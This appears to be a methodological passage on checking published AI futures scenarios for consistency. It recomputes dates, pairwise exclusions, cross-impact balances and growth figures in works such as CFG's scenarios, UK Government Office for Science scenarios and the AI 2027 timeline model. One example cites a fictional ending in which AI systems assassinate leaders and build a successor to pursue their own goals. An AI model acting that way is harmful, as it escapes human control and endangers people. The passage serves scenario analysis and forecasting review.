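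The same reasoning works for any loop. Each condition has the form *B* − *A* ≤ *w*, where *A* and *B* are dates. When the reviewer adds up the conditions around a loop, every date appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side comes to zero. The total on the right therefore can't be negative if all the conditions hold.

Conversely, if no loop has a negative total, some set of dates satisfies every condition. Dechter and colleagues, who credit this theorem to earlier researchers, prove it by constructing such a set. They pick a reference date and give each event the smallest total along any route of arrows from it to the event. If an arrow runs from A to B, one route to B goes through A, so B's date can be no later than A's date plus *w*. Every condition therefore holds. These dates are also the latest possible for each event, and running the calculation in reverse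 gives the earliest.

The size of a negative total shows how much has to change, which is two months in the example. The company could start training in November, finish in four months, deploy an early version two months before training ends, or wait until 1 July to deploy. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one of these changes over another.

Statements with alternatives take more work to check. The paper's example is a story about two men travelling to work. John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20, by car or on a bus that takes at least an hour. Fred arrives at work between 8:00 and 8:10, by car or in a carpool that takes 40 to 50 minutes. John arrives 10 to 20 minutes after Fred leaves home. If John took the bus, he arrived at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred left home no earlier than 7:50. A carpool would then have got Fred to work at 8:30 at the earliest, twenty minutes after the 8:10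 limit. The other three combinations are possible. Each combination needs its own graph, so ten two-way choices would require 1,024 graphs. Scenario reviewers usually need far fewer, since most narratives follow one course of events and branch only at the endings.

Published scenarios are rarely as exact as these examples, so the result of a check often depends on how the reviewer reads vague dates. In Loss of Control, one of the endings of Take-off, AI systems assassinate dozens of leaders in early 2032. The systems need six weeks to work out how to build a successor that will pursue their combined goals. "Four months later" the successor begins to reshape the world, in an epilogue that also opens in early 2032. Özcan and colleagues divide years into early, mid and late, so suppose that "early" ends on 1 May. If the six weeks follow the attacks and the four months follow the six weeks, the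 loop comes to 0 − 1.5 − 4 + 4 = −1.5 months, a contradiction. If "early" means the first half of the year, the total is +0.5 and the dates fit. Even with the 1 May cutoff, the dates fit exactly if the systems did their design work before the attacks and the four months run from the attacks. The reviewer should ask the authors what they meant before reporting an error.

Sometimes the reviewer has to supply a number that the text leaves out. In the scenario Big AI, European governments are still arguing about where to build huge data centres, called Gigafactories, sometime between mid-2025 and early 2026, and the first ones begin operating in early 2026. Dividing the year into thirds again, at most twelve months separate the argument from the opening. If construction takes at least 18 months, the loop comes to 0 − 18 + 12 = −6, so the dates conflict. But the 18 months are the reviewer's assumption,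 and the authors could reply that the argument was about later sites. Diplomacy, by the same authors, has the Gigafactories only nearing completion in the first half of 2028. The two scenarios are separate futures, so this is not a contradiction, but it suggests that the authors don't expect such sites to open within a year.

### Slips on published pages

Authors sometimes correct a web page without announcing it. A reviewer should therefore reopen the page before reporting a conflict, confirm that the passage is unchanged, and keep a dated copy. CFG's methodology still had its errors in May 2026, and the web edition of *AI Scenarios 2030* had the chart errors described below in June 2026. These are minor errors in supporting text and do not overturn the scenarios.

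Reading a claim charitably can show how to correct it, as with CFG's misdating of DeepSeek's release. The same sentence puts the AI Action Summit after the April 2025 cutoff, although the summit took place in Paris in February 2025. DeepSeek has released several models, so CFG might have meant a later one, but that wouldn't explain the error about the summit. The sentence makes sense if CFG meant events after its structured feedback sessions in November 2024, because CFG's point is that the scenarios took account of these events without such feedback. Replacing the cutoff date with the date of the sessions would correct the sentence.

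The two names missing from CFG's list of 20 experts may also have a simple explanation. CFG thanks four organisations for contributing several experts each, but the list includes nobody from one of them, the Beijing-based Concordia AI. If CFG left out two people from Concordia, the total would be 20. However, CFG describes the expert group as independent, and three of the people listed are CFG senior fellows, whom it elsewhere counts as part of its internal team. Without them, the list has 15 names and five are missing. Some participants may have preferred to stay anonymous, in which case a footnote would be enough to explain the gap.

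In the scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science, the heading for Slow Burn gives security a score of 4, but the chart description puts it at around 5. The PDF edition also has 4 in the heading, so the chart description is probably wrong. The story fits a 4 better too, since malicious actors can still hijack AI agents and fake media has damaged trust in elections.

A reviewer who finds one such error should check the other charts. Across the five charts, 27 of the 30 descriptions are compatible with the headings. The exceptions are security, labour displacement in Slow Burn, and global cooperation in Augmented Growth, which the Government Office for Science describes as around 4 under a heading of 5. Labour displacement scores 1 but is described as "just above 0". The same description puts capability and adoption, which also score 1, at around 1, which weakens the defence that a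 score of 1 sits near the centre of a chart running from 0 to 5. Readers who rely on the descriptions because they cannot see the charts will get three wrong scores.

One disagreement between CFG's methodology and its stories may be more than a slip. Take-off assumes as a baseline that new data centres let training compute, the computing power used to train a model, grow more than fivefold a year. For its charts, CFG starts from growth of 3.5 times a year and reduces the rate over time. Both could be true, because companies might not use all the capacity they have. But the story also has leading models passing 10²⁹ operations by the summer of 2028. CFG's figure for 2024 is 4.6 × 10²⁶, and four years of growth at 3.5 times a year, even without the slowdown, would reach only about 7 × 10²⁸. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the story counts several rounds of later training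 and the charts count only the largest single run. The scenario might still work at the slower rate, because the main cause of the takeoff is AI systems improving their successors, but CFG would need to say whether it does.

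## Testing which assumptions can hold together

Reviewers can use a claim list to find conflicts in a finished text. But authors who build several scenarios usually first choose which assumptions to combine in each one, and a mistake there can affect everything they write afterwards. The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) both listed a few factors, gave each factor two possible states, listed every combination and discarded those whose states seemed incompatible. Planners call this morphological analysis. An outsider can repeat the discarding step if the authors publish which combinations they discarded and why.

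### From combinations to pairs

The number of combinations is the product of the number of states each factor can take, so it grows quickly as factors are added. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and ten factors with four states each give more than a million, too many for anyone to judge one at a time. Cross-consistency assessment avoids this problem by judging pairs of states. If two states can't hold together, reviewers can discard every combination that contains both.

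The number of pairs to judge is

Σ nᵢnⱼ, summed over all pairs of factors i and j,

where nᵢ is the number of states of factor i. Nine yes-or-no factors form 36 pairs of factors, each with 4 pairs of states, so they need 144 judgements. The ten larger factors need only 720.

*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) distinguishes three reasons for ruling out a pair of assumptions. A logical conflict is a contradiction in terms, such as a company that leads every rival by at least a year and leads one of them by six months. An empirical conflict is a pair that could hold in principle but is highly implausible in practice, such as two countries fighting a war while inspecting each other's datacentres. A normative conflict is a pair that somebody rejects because of their values or policies, as when a ministry refuses to plan for futures in which it breaks its own laws. Ritchey advises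 analysts to take care with normative exclusions and label them clearly. Labelling the other two would also help reviewers, because new evidence can overturn an empirical exclusion but not a logical one.

The assessment can typically shrink the list of combinations by 90% or even 99%, according to Ritchey. The reduction can be this large because one bad pair rules out a whole combination, and a combination of ten factors contains 45 pairs. If one pair in ten is bad, and the bad pairs are scattered at random, only about 0.9% of the combinations survive. With five factors, each combination has 10 pairs, and about 35% survive.

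### The British shortlist

In 2023 the Government Office for Science described two extreme outcomes for each of five critical uncertainties, which gave 32 possible combinations. Officials cut these to 13 by testing which of 40 pairs of outcomes could hold together. Experts then chose five of the 13 by vote, but the other eight may be just as consistent.

Ruling out four pairs of assumptions would be enough to reduce the 32 combinations to 13, if the pairs linked the five uncertainties in a chain. But the method chapter doesn't list the excluded pairs, so a reviewer can't tell whether the officials ruled out four or twelve, or whether they would still rule out the same ones today.

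The test also covered only the extremes, which the Office called unrealistically binary. The Office put the detail back later, when it wrote the narratives. The AI "Wild West" scenario scores 3 out of 5 for both capability and use, so it depends on middle states that nobody had tested in pairs.

Some of the extremes combined several assumptions. "Higher use" meant that people and businesses use AI a great deal, that companies and government consult the public, and that this helps people feel positive about AI. A country where everyone uses AI at work but resents it fits neither end of that scale. An official who rejected "higher use" together with "less safe" might have objected only to the assumption that the public would feel positive, but the rejection would also have ruled out heavy use of unsafe AI.

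The 2026 update, also by the Government Office for Science, has six uncertainties. The Office says it used the same methodology but does not report repeating the elimination. The update's method chapter describes the 32 combinations, the 13 that remained and the vote only as steps in making the original set. For the new set, it reports rewritten evidence, revised scales, workshops and peer review, but no new count or vote. A sixth two-ended scale would have doubled the combinations to 64 and added 20 pairs to the original 40. Some of the old judgements would also have needed review, because officials had moved constraints such as computing power from the access factor to the capability factor.

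The 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but none of the five 2026 scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI leads to more use, though it acknowledges among its limitations that capable AI could still be little used if access is restricted or if laws and organisational habits get in the way. A policy team that tests a plan against all five scenarios will therefore miss a future that the Office itself considers possible.

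### CFG's four exclusion rules

CFG published much more about its elimination, so outsiders can find mistakes in it. Its nine yes-or-no factors are economically useful agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, scalable alignment, a narrow US lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models, escalating US–China rivalry and a multilateral safety agreement. Scalable alignment means someone knows how to make AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work. Open-weight models are models anyone can download.

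CFG examined pairs and triplets of factors and printed four exclusions, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| Rule | Excluded case, as printed | CFG's reason | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Scalable alignment = 0, automated research = 0 | Misalignment is less dangerous if AI can't speed up its own development | Relevance |
| Front-runner | Front-runner = 1, narrow US lead = 1, agreement = 0 | The two leads can't coexist without an agreement | Logical or empirical, depending on the definition |
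| Open weights | Open-weight models = 1, guardrails = 0 | Futures with misuse matter more for policy | Relevance |
| Arms race | Rivalry = 1, automated research = 0 | AI would not become a security priority without rapid gains | Empirical |

The rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The alignment and arms-race rules involve three factors and allow five combinations of them. If AI research is automated, alignment can be solved or unsolved, with or without a rivalry, which gives four combinations. If it isn't, the rules allow only solved alignment without a rivalry. The front-runner rule removes one of the eight combinations of its three factors, leaving seven, and the open-weights rule leaves three of four. No rule involves useful agents, so that factor keeps both its states. The total is therefore 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

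CFG then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten main narratives. Its rules had removed 59% of the combinations, the same share that the British team eliminated, and both teams relied on judgement for the rest.

#### Two definitions of a narrow lead

A clear front-runner is a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors. The effect of the front-runner rule depends on which of CFG's two definitions of a narrow US lead applies. The lead is less than one year in the table of factors but at least one year in the explanation of the rule.

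Suppose that an American company is 18 months ahead of everyone, making it a clear front-runner, and there is no international agreement. Under the table's definition, the US lead isn't narrow, so the rule doesn't apply and this future stays in. Under the definition in the explanation, the lead is narrow, so the rule excludes this future. That would be odd, because an American front-runner is by definition at least a year ahead of China, which would guarantee a "narrow" lead and make the two factors compatible.

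The table's definition makes much better sense of the rule. An American company can't be a year ahead of all its competitors and less than a year ahead of a Chinese one. CFG also allows the front-runner to be a multilateral consortium, and under an international agreement such a consortium could be far ahead of both countries while the two stayed close to each other. That would explain why the rule applies only when there is no agreement. (A Chinese front-runner would also leave the US "less than one year ahead", in the sense of being behind, but the factor's name suggests that CFG wasn't thinking of this.)

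On this reading of the rule, checking pairs is not always enough. A front-runner can coexist with a narrow US lead if the front-runner is a consortium. A front-runner can exist without an agreement if it is an American company well ahead of China. A narrow US lead without an agreement is also possible. A front-runner, a narrow US lead and no agreement cannot all hold together, but an analyst who checked only pairs would have kept that combination (1, 1, 0). Checking every triplet is laborious, however, because nine yes-or-no factors have 84 triplets with eight combinations each, which adds 672 judgements to the 144 for pairs.

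#### The wrong half of the open-weights rule

CFG states that its focus is futures in which people misuse powerful open-weight models, so it leaves out futures in which such models exist without large-scale misuse. The code should therefore exclude the combination open-weight models = 1, guardrails = 1, since guardrails = 1 means that guardrails are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse. The printed code has guardrails = 0 instead, which excludes the misuse futures that CFG intended to study and leaves in those without large-scale misuse.

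The corrected code also leaves 210 combinations, because the rule still removes one case in four. Only 140 of them are on the printed list. The other 70 on that list have open-weight models and adequate guardrails, and the correction replaces them with 70 that have open-weight models and inadequate guardrails. A reviewer who compared only the totals would miss the change.

The error is probably confined to the printed code, because CFG's published scenario Decentralised Mayhem, in which developers rush to build closed models to fend off AI-driven cyberattacks, looks like the sort of future that the code excludes. The definition also needs fixing, since it covers guardrails only in closed models and biological design tools. Perfect guardrails in those systems would not stop someone from misusing a model they had downloaded.

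#### Irrelevant is not inconsistent

CFG says that it discarded combinations for being inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and that many were more than one of these. A reader of the final scenarios can't tell which reason applied. If CFG had used only the front-runner and arms-race rules, which are at least based on judgments that something is unlikely, 336 combinations would have survived. CFG discarded the other 126 because it thought them less useful.

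This is a legitimate way to keep a project manageable, but it means that a future can be missing from the set even if CFG found no contradiction in it. For example, the set includes no future in which a country has powerful open-weight models and avoids a disaster, although CFG says that combination isn't unlikely.

The alignment rule excludes the pair of no automated research and no solution to alignment, which described the world when CFG was writing. Taken literally, the rule requires every future without automated research to include a solution to alignment, as 42 of the 210 surviving combinations do. On a more charitable reading, CFG thought that alignment made no difference in these futures, so it merged each pair of otherwise identical combinations and kept one to stand for both. That would be sensible, but the remaining combination should then be labeled "either", not "1".

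The rules also allow some doubtful combinations. In 84 of the 210, AI agents can make the whole of AI research at least three times faster but can't reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps. This is logically possible, since an agent could be excellent at machine learning and bad at booking travel, but it is at least as hard to believe as an arms race without automated research, which CFG excluded.

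The rules also keep 48 combinations, half of them among those 84, that include both an escalating US–China rivalry and a signed, binding agreement between the two countries. These may be consistent, because the rivalry could come first and lead to the agreement. Yes-or-no factors record whether something happens but not when, so the reviewer can't tell until the narrative gives the order of events.

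### Adding up the pushes

Most assumptions about AI neither require nor exclude each other. Fast progress may make it harder for governments to cooperate, but it doesn't make cooperation impossible, so a yes-or-no test must accept the pair. A scenario can pass even if it contains a dozen pairs in which one assumption makes the other less likely. Cross-impact balance (CIB) adds up these effects. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics of the method, which dates from 2001.

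Experts first score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A reviewer then takes a scenario, meaning one state for each factor, and adds up the scores that all the other factors give to each state of a particular factor. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state that scores higher than the one it is in. In symbols, for every factor j and every alternative state l,

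Σᵢ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ → l),

where zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario, and C(zᵢ → l) is the score that this state gives to state l of factor j.

A small invented example has three factors: capability grows fast or slowly, cooperation is high or low, and security is strong or weak. Suppose a panel of experts agrees on these scores.

| If this holds | it promotes |
|---|---|
| Fast capability | Low cooperation by 2, weak security by 1 |
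| Slow capability | High cooperation by 1, strong security by 1 |
| Low cooperation | Weak security by 2, fast capability by 1 |
| High cooperation | Strong security by 2, slow capability by 1 |
| Weak security | Low cooperation by 1 |
| Strong security | High cooperation by 1 |

The opposite state always gets the same score with a minus sign. For example, fast capability gives low cooperation a score of +2 and high cooperation a score of −2. Security has no direct effect on capability.

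The hopeful scenario of fast capability, high cooperation and strong security fails because two of its three assumptions are inconsistent with the rest. High cooperation gets −2 from fast capability and +1 from strong security, a total of −1, while low cooperation gets +1, so cooperation should be low. Fast capability gets −1 from high cooperation, while slow capability gets +1, so capability should be slow. Only strong security is consistent with the other assumptions, with −1 from fast capability and +2 from high cooperation.

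The next table gives the total for each state in all eight scenarios. Because the opposite state has the opposite total, a scenario passes if none of its three numbers is negative.

| Capability | Cooperation | Security | Totals, in the same order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Low | Weak | +1, +3, +3 | Passes |
| Fast | Low | Strong | +1, +1, −3 | Fails |
| Fast | High | Weak | −1, −3, −1 | Fails |
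| Fast | High | Strong | −1, −1, +1 | Fails |
| Slow | Low | Weak | −1, 0, +1 | Fails |
| Slow | Low | Strong | −1, −2, −1 | Fails |
| Slow | High | Weak | +1, 0, −3 | Fails |
| Slow | High | Strong | +1, +2, +3 | Passes |

The two combinations that pass are a dangerous race and a slow, orderly world. A yes-or-no test would have kept all eight combinations, since no two states in the example exclude each other.

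#### Repairing a scenario step by step

With three factors, a reviewer can check every scenario by hand. For larger problems, Weimer-Jehle describes a search he calls succession. It starts from any scenario, moves every factor that is in the wrong state to its highest-scoring state, and recalculates. It repeats this until nothing changes, which means the scenario is consistent, or until it returns to an earlier scenario and begins to cycle.

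The hopeful scenario does end in a cycle. Capability changes to slow and cooperation changes to low at the same time, giving slow, low, strong. All three factors are then in the wrong state, and changing them gives fast, high, weak. All three are wrong again, and changing them leads back to slow, low, strong.

Changing one factor at a time, starting with the most inconsistent, avoids the loop. Here capability and cooperation are equally inconsistent, so the reviewer has to choose which to change first. Slowing capability gives slow, high, strong, which is consistent. Lowering cooperation gives fast, low, strong, after which security weakens and the search ends in the race. The same faulty scenario can therefore lead to either of the two consistent ones, depending on which assumption the reviewer changes first. The same scenarios are consistent under all of Weimer-Jehle's versions of succession,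 so the choice of version affects only the route from a faulty scenario to a consistent one. A reviewer who suggests repairs to an author should still offer both, because their lessons are very different.

#### What a failure means

A scenario with fast capability, high cooperation and strong security conflicts with the panel's opinions about what tends to cause what, but it is logically possible. If the panel decided that fast capability lowers cooperation by 1 instead of 2, and that high cooperation does not slow capability, the scenario would pass, with ties for two of its factors. A scenario in which a company is both more and less than a year ahead of the same rival would fail whatever the panel's opinions, because it contradicts itself.

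Published scenarios do contain such combinations. In Augmented Growth, by the Government Office for Science, AI progress continues, allied countries share safety standards and systems are mostly secure. A reviewer using the panel's scores would flag this scenario, but only to ask which score the Office disagrees with. In CFG's Diplomacy, a frightening security failure persuades governments to cooperate, so CFG would presumably give weak security a positive score for high cooperation.

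It is also useful to know how badly a scenario fails. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, calculates a margin for each factor, which is the total for its present state minus the highest total among the alternatives. The scenario's margin is the lowest of these. It is −2 for the hopeful scenario (fast, high, strong) and −6 for fast, low, strong, where nothing supports strong security. A small disagreement about the scores could explain the first failure, but the second scenario would need a much stronger justification.

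A pass can be just as fragile. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five acquaintances each agree with a statement, disagree or have no opinion, and some of them influence others. Only two of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations are consistent. In one, nobody has an opinion. It passes mainly because hardly anyone is under pressure to change their view, so the possible views tie. In the other, two people agree and three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same view in both consistent scenarios, although neither influences the other directly. CIB can reveal indirect connections like this, which a reviewer comparing pairs of statements would have no reason to look for.

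Some sets of judgements allow no consistent scenario at all. Suppose that weak security frightens governments into cooperating, cooperation makes security strong, strong security makes governments complacent, and complacency makes security weak again. Each of the four combinations of security and cooperation contradicts one of these judgements, so all four fail the test. Yet the judgements together describe a plausible world that goes from scare to reform and back. Ross reports a criticism by Salo and colleagues that tests of this kind can admit very few scenarios or none, and responds to part of the problem by measuring how far a scenario is from a stable state at each date. This measure suits AI risk scenarios, which are mostly about upheaval. A reviewer should apply the ordinary test to the end state, or to a period described as settled, and expect failures in the middle of a crisis.

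CIB adds the scores, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of conditions. If fast progress harms cooperation only when security is weak, no single score for that effect can be right in every scenario. The experts need an extra rule that changes the score when both conditions hold. Ross also warns against treating CIB as a tested model of the world. It is structured expert judgement, and calculating precisely from the scores doesn't make them more accurate.

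### Testing the climate panel's scenarios

The best-known use of CIB on somebody else's scenarios comes from climate research. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, based the scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* on four main storylines about population, economies, technology and politics. Climate researchers used the scenarios widely, but critics complained that the usual way of designing scenarios gave too little assurance that the storylines were internally consistent.

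Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored four published storylines using cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis. They also generated a very large number of other combinations of the same kinds of assumption and ranked them all by consistency. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and they underrepresented one type of future, with highly carbon-intensive development.

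The second finding is probably more useful to reviewers of AI scenarios. A reviewer who read the four storylines carefully might find a strained assumption in one of them, but would have to generate alternatives to find a consistent future that the storylines left out. In a fellowship report on the same work, Schweizer calls the approach a disaggregation technique, meaning that it replaces one large judgement about a storyline with many small ones. A critic can then dispute a single score without rejecting the whole storyline.

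Given the judgements in the matrix, the low scores show which storylines needed more explanation. They don't prove that any of the storylines was impossible, for the same reason that the hopeful AI scenario isn't impossible.

In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) responded to the study and mostly approved of it. He concluded that CIB should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and more useful if combined with techniques that ensure diverse scenarios. But he raised the serious concern that the most consistent combinations in a large field may differ in only a single minor factor, so a planner who took the top five could end up with five nearly identical scenarios.

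Later practice suggests that consistency alone is rarely enough to decide which scenarios to use. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) compares 16 energy studies. One of them, on the German energy transition, used CIB to produce 1,725 storylines for statistical analysis, and the team developed four of these in detail. Someone still had to choose those four, much as the British experts had to vote on their 13.

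### An AI model as the expert panel

The main obstacle to using CIB is the number of judgements experts must make. A typical study has 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each, according to Weimer-Jehle and colleagues. CFG's nine yes-or-no factors would require 288 scores, since each factor can affect every other and the effect may differ in each direction. Fifteen factors with three states each would require 1,890.

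Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave that job to a language model. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to study Germany's energy transition up to 2050, with 15 factors that could each take three states. The model played five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. It chose the factors, defined their states and agreed on a score for every cell of the matrix. They told it to argue, record dissent and not agree too quickly.

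The model also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. In each of 10,000 simulated runs, the software varied the scores at random, more where confidence was low, and tracked the factors in five-year steps, so it could count how often a given outcome appeared. Human panels would benefit from doing the same, because a reviewer could see whether a scenario passes with a wide range of scores or only with one exact set. The panel added a rule where it thought two conditions reinforced each other. One such rule was that high public acceptance together with fast permitting strengthens the effect of permitting on the electricity grid.

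The approach costs little, and Ross and Ross have published the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. Anyone who doubts a score can look up the argument behind it, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. But one model played all five experts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who learned about energy separately. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could take the roles, or that human experts could step in at any stage, but they did neither in their demonstration. The same model later played ten stakeholders who chose the preferred pathway and three specialists who turned it into numbers.

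Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the CIB test without telling a coherent story. Each state may fit the scores even though the states together are hard to justify as a narrative, and any such problem carries into the later stages. They recommend checking the storyline again, especially if the scenario is meant for communication or decisions.

The panel's chosen pathway could benefit from that consistency check. In its story summary, emissions stay at a medium level from 2025 until a decisive shift in 2035. In its numerical description, emissions remain flat through 2040 and fall sharply only after climate policy tightens in 2045. Perhaps the panel tied the emissions figures to policy rather than to the decarbonisation factor. If so, the story and the figures are inconsistent about what Germany has achieved by 2040.

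Nothing in the matrix also explains why a German government would tighten policy in 2045, the year the country is supposed to reach net zero, and not ten years earlier. Before choosing a pathway, the panel had screened out candidates with a late rush or with large jumps that lacked a credible explanation. This one survived, although its jump in policy came from a random draw.

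## Checking the numbers and models behind a scenario

A scenario can have consistent assumptions and still contain inconsistent numbers. A reviewer can usually redo the arithmetic without being an expert on the scenario's subject. The best approach is to check the units first, then work out what growth rate each stated change requires, and then add up the totals, because time, money and electricity are limited in every scenario. If the authors have published a model, the reviewer can also run it and check whether its results match the scenario.

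### Recomputing a growth figure

In *AI 2027*, AI systems can do software tasks by March 2027 that would take a skilled person years, and they succeed 80% of the time. The scenario bases this on extending a trend from METR, which times people on a set of tasks and then finds how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops below a given level. That length, in human working time, is the AI's time horizon. *AI 2027* starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025.

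"Years" here means working years, which are about 2,000 hours each. Two years of work is therefore 4,000 hours. Going from 15 minutes to 4,000 hours is a 16,000-fold increase, or about 14 doublings, which must fit into about 24 months. A reviewer who mistakenly uses calendar years, at 8,760 hours each, will count two doublings too many.

METR had found a doubling time of about four months since 2024. At that pace, 24 months is enough for only six doublings and a horizon of 16 hours, so the claim depends on the trend speeding up. The authors state this condition, and their chart's caption gives a rate: each doubling is 15% easier than the one before. If "easier" means "faster", then n doublings take

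T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months, where T is the length of the first doubling and r is 0.85. With T = 4 and n = 14, the total is 23.9 months, so the caption and the story agree almost exactly.

However, the timeline model published with the scenario used 10%. With r = 0.9, the same 14 doublings take about 31 months, which would put the event in the autumn of 2027. The model also includes AI speeding up research, which can bring the date back to March 2027, but the chart does not show this.

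Even a simple subtraction is worth checking. A footnote in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* estimates how fast horizons had grown by the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. They had risen from 15 minutes to 26, which is 0.79 of a doubling. Counting from 1 April, the authors divide 3.2 months by 0.79 and get a doubling time of about four months, "on the recent trend". But 1 April to 7 August is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, between METR's recent trend and its older one of seven months. The argument doesn't depend on this mistake, and the corrected figure is closer to the 5.5 to 6 months the authors had come to favour.

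### How the timeline model works

The model forecasts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. It has two versions. In the simpler one, time horizon extension, Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic each followed the same steps with their own estimates:

1. Start from the 15-minute time horizon and a doubling time of about 4.5 months.
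2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic six weeks.
3. Choose the shape of the growth curve. In 40–45% of runs each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth). In most of the others the doubling time stays the same (exponential growth), and in 10% it lengthens.
4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.
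5. Shorten the total wait to allow for AI helping with AI research.
6. Repeat the calculation many times with random draws of the uncertain inputs, which gives a spread of dates.

The other version, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends time horizons to a lower threshold and adds an estimated delay for each remaining gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

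With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the simpler version of the model and December 2028 in the other. In the story, one arrives in March 2027. A story can follow one of the model's faster runs without contradicting the model, but the model then supports it as a possibility, not as the central forecast.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code. One of the main objections was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, even without any help from AI researchers.

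The starting point has little effect on such a curve. Getting from a time horizon of 15 minutes to Lifland's ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If AI systems instead began at 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter, they would need 36 more doublings, but the total would rise only to just under 45 months. With a constant doubling time, those extra doublings would add more than 13 years. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full model and found that the most likely date was still 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because of the runs with ordinary exponential growth.

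The authors replied that this test changes one input and wrongly leaves another fixed. They assume that each doubling gets easier as the AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. Under that assumption, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and roughly 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The starting point therefore matters a great deal, provided the doubling time changes with it. This answers the charge of absurdity well, but it also means that nobody should vary the two inputs separately, which a user of the published code could easily do.

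The authors also defended letting the time horizon become infinite. METR defines time horizons by how long tasks take people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. If such an AI is ever built with finite computing power, its time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The authors added that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one long task should carry over to others. They now think they gave superexponential growth too little weight.

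Neither argument establishes the 10% figure. Lifland later estimated how hard various doublings are relative to each other, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He got a shrinkage of about 7% per doubling when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30% when he compared weeks with years. No single percentage fits both, and he accepts that the curve is probably too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. His team tried other curves, found none that was better and about as simple, and settled on 8% for its next model.

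### Running the model backwards

A reviewer can also run a model backward and compare its output with what is known about the past. When titotal did this, the code implied that AI research in early 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022. In the supporting documents, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. For earlier years, the code gave speeds lower than researchers would reach without AI.

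The authors conceded a bug here. They had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed that AI provides, but the code interpolated the total speed. AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 at the start of a run and by 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. Halfway between, the published code gave the geometric mean of those two numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, instead of the intended 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later.

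The corrected model matched past time horizons much better when growth was superexponential and worse when it was exponential. The authors attribute the good fit largely to luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They say they would have found the bug if they had.

### A graph from somewhere else

The scenario's website had a chart of time horizons rising to the level of a superhuman coder, and two of the scenario's authors later posted updates in which new AI models landed close to the chart's curve. The curve did not come from the timeline model. Titotal noticed this partly by measuring the curve. The doubling from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and the next took about a year, a drop of a third rather than the 15% stated in the caption.

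The authors agreed that they should have plotted a real run or labelled the curve more clearly. Months later they found that the curve was the wrong shape because the code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the time horizon itself. The plotted curve lay at the edge of the range of model runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

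They did dispute how much this mattered, noting that the caption never claimed the curve came from the model. They also argue that using the wrong curve understated their case, because it was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so results that only kept up with it were ahead of the model. They are right about the direction of the error, but readers use a chart like this to judge whether a forecast is coming true, so its curve has to be the forecast regardless of which side the error favours.

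### The benchmark that dropped out

In the write-up, an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores projected that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence. The simulations instead used each forecaster's own range, which was September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. A reader could reasonably have thought the forecast was based on the fitted curve.

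The authors replied that they had adjusted the projection on purpose, because Lifland thought it too certain, and that the write-up did list the adjusted dates. (Titotal retracted an earlier claim that it didn't.) They added a sentence saying that the dates are "informed by but not only derived from" the curve. Using judgement to adjust a projection isn't inconsistent. The fault was in presenting the projection as if it had more influence on the dates than it did.

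They conceded less about the curve's ceiling, which they had set by judgement at 2.0. When Titotal fitted the curve without imposing a ceiling, it levelled off almost immediately. In reply, they pointed out that this fit levelled off at about 0.5, while the benchmark's own reference solutions score 1. That seems to rule out Titotal's fit, but not to establish 2.0 as the right ceiling.

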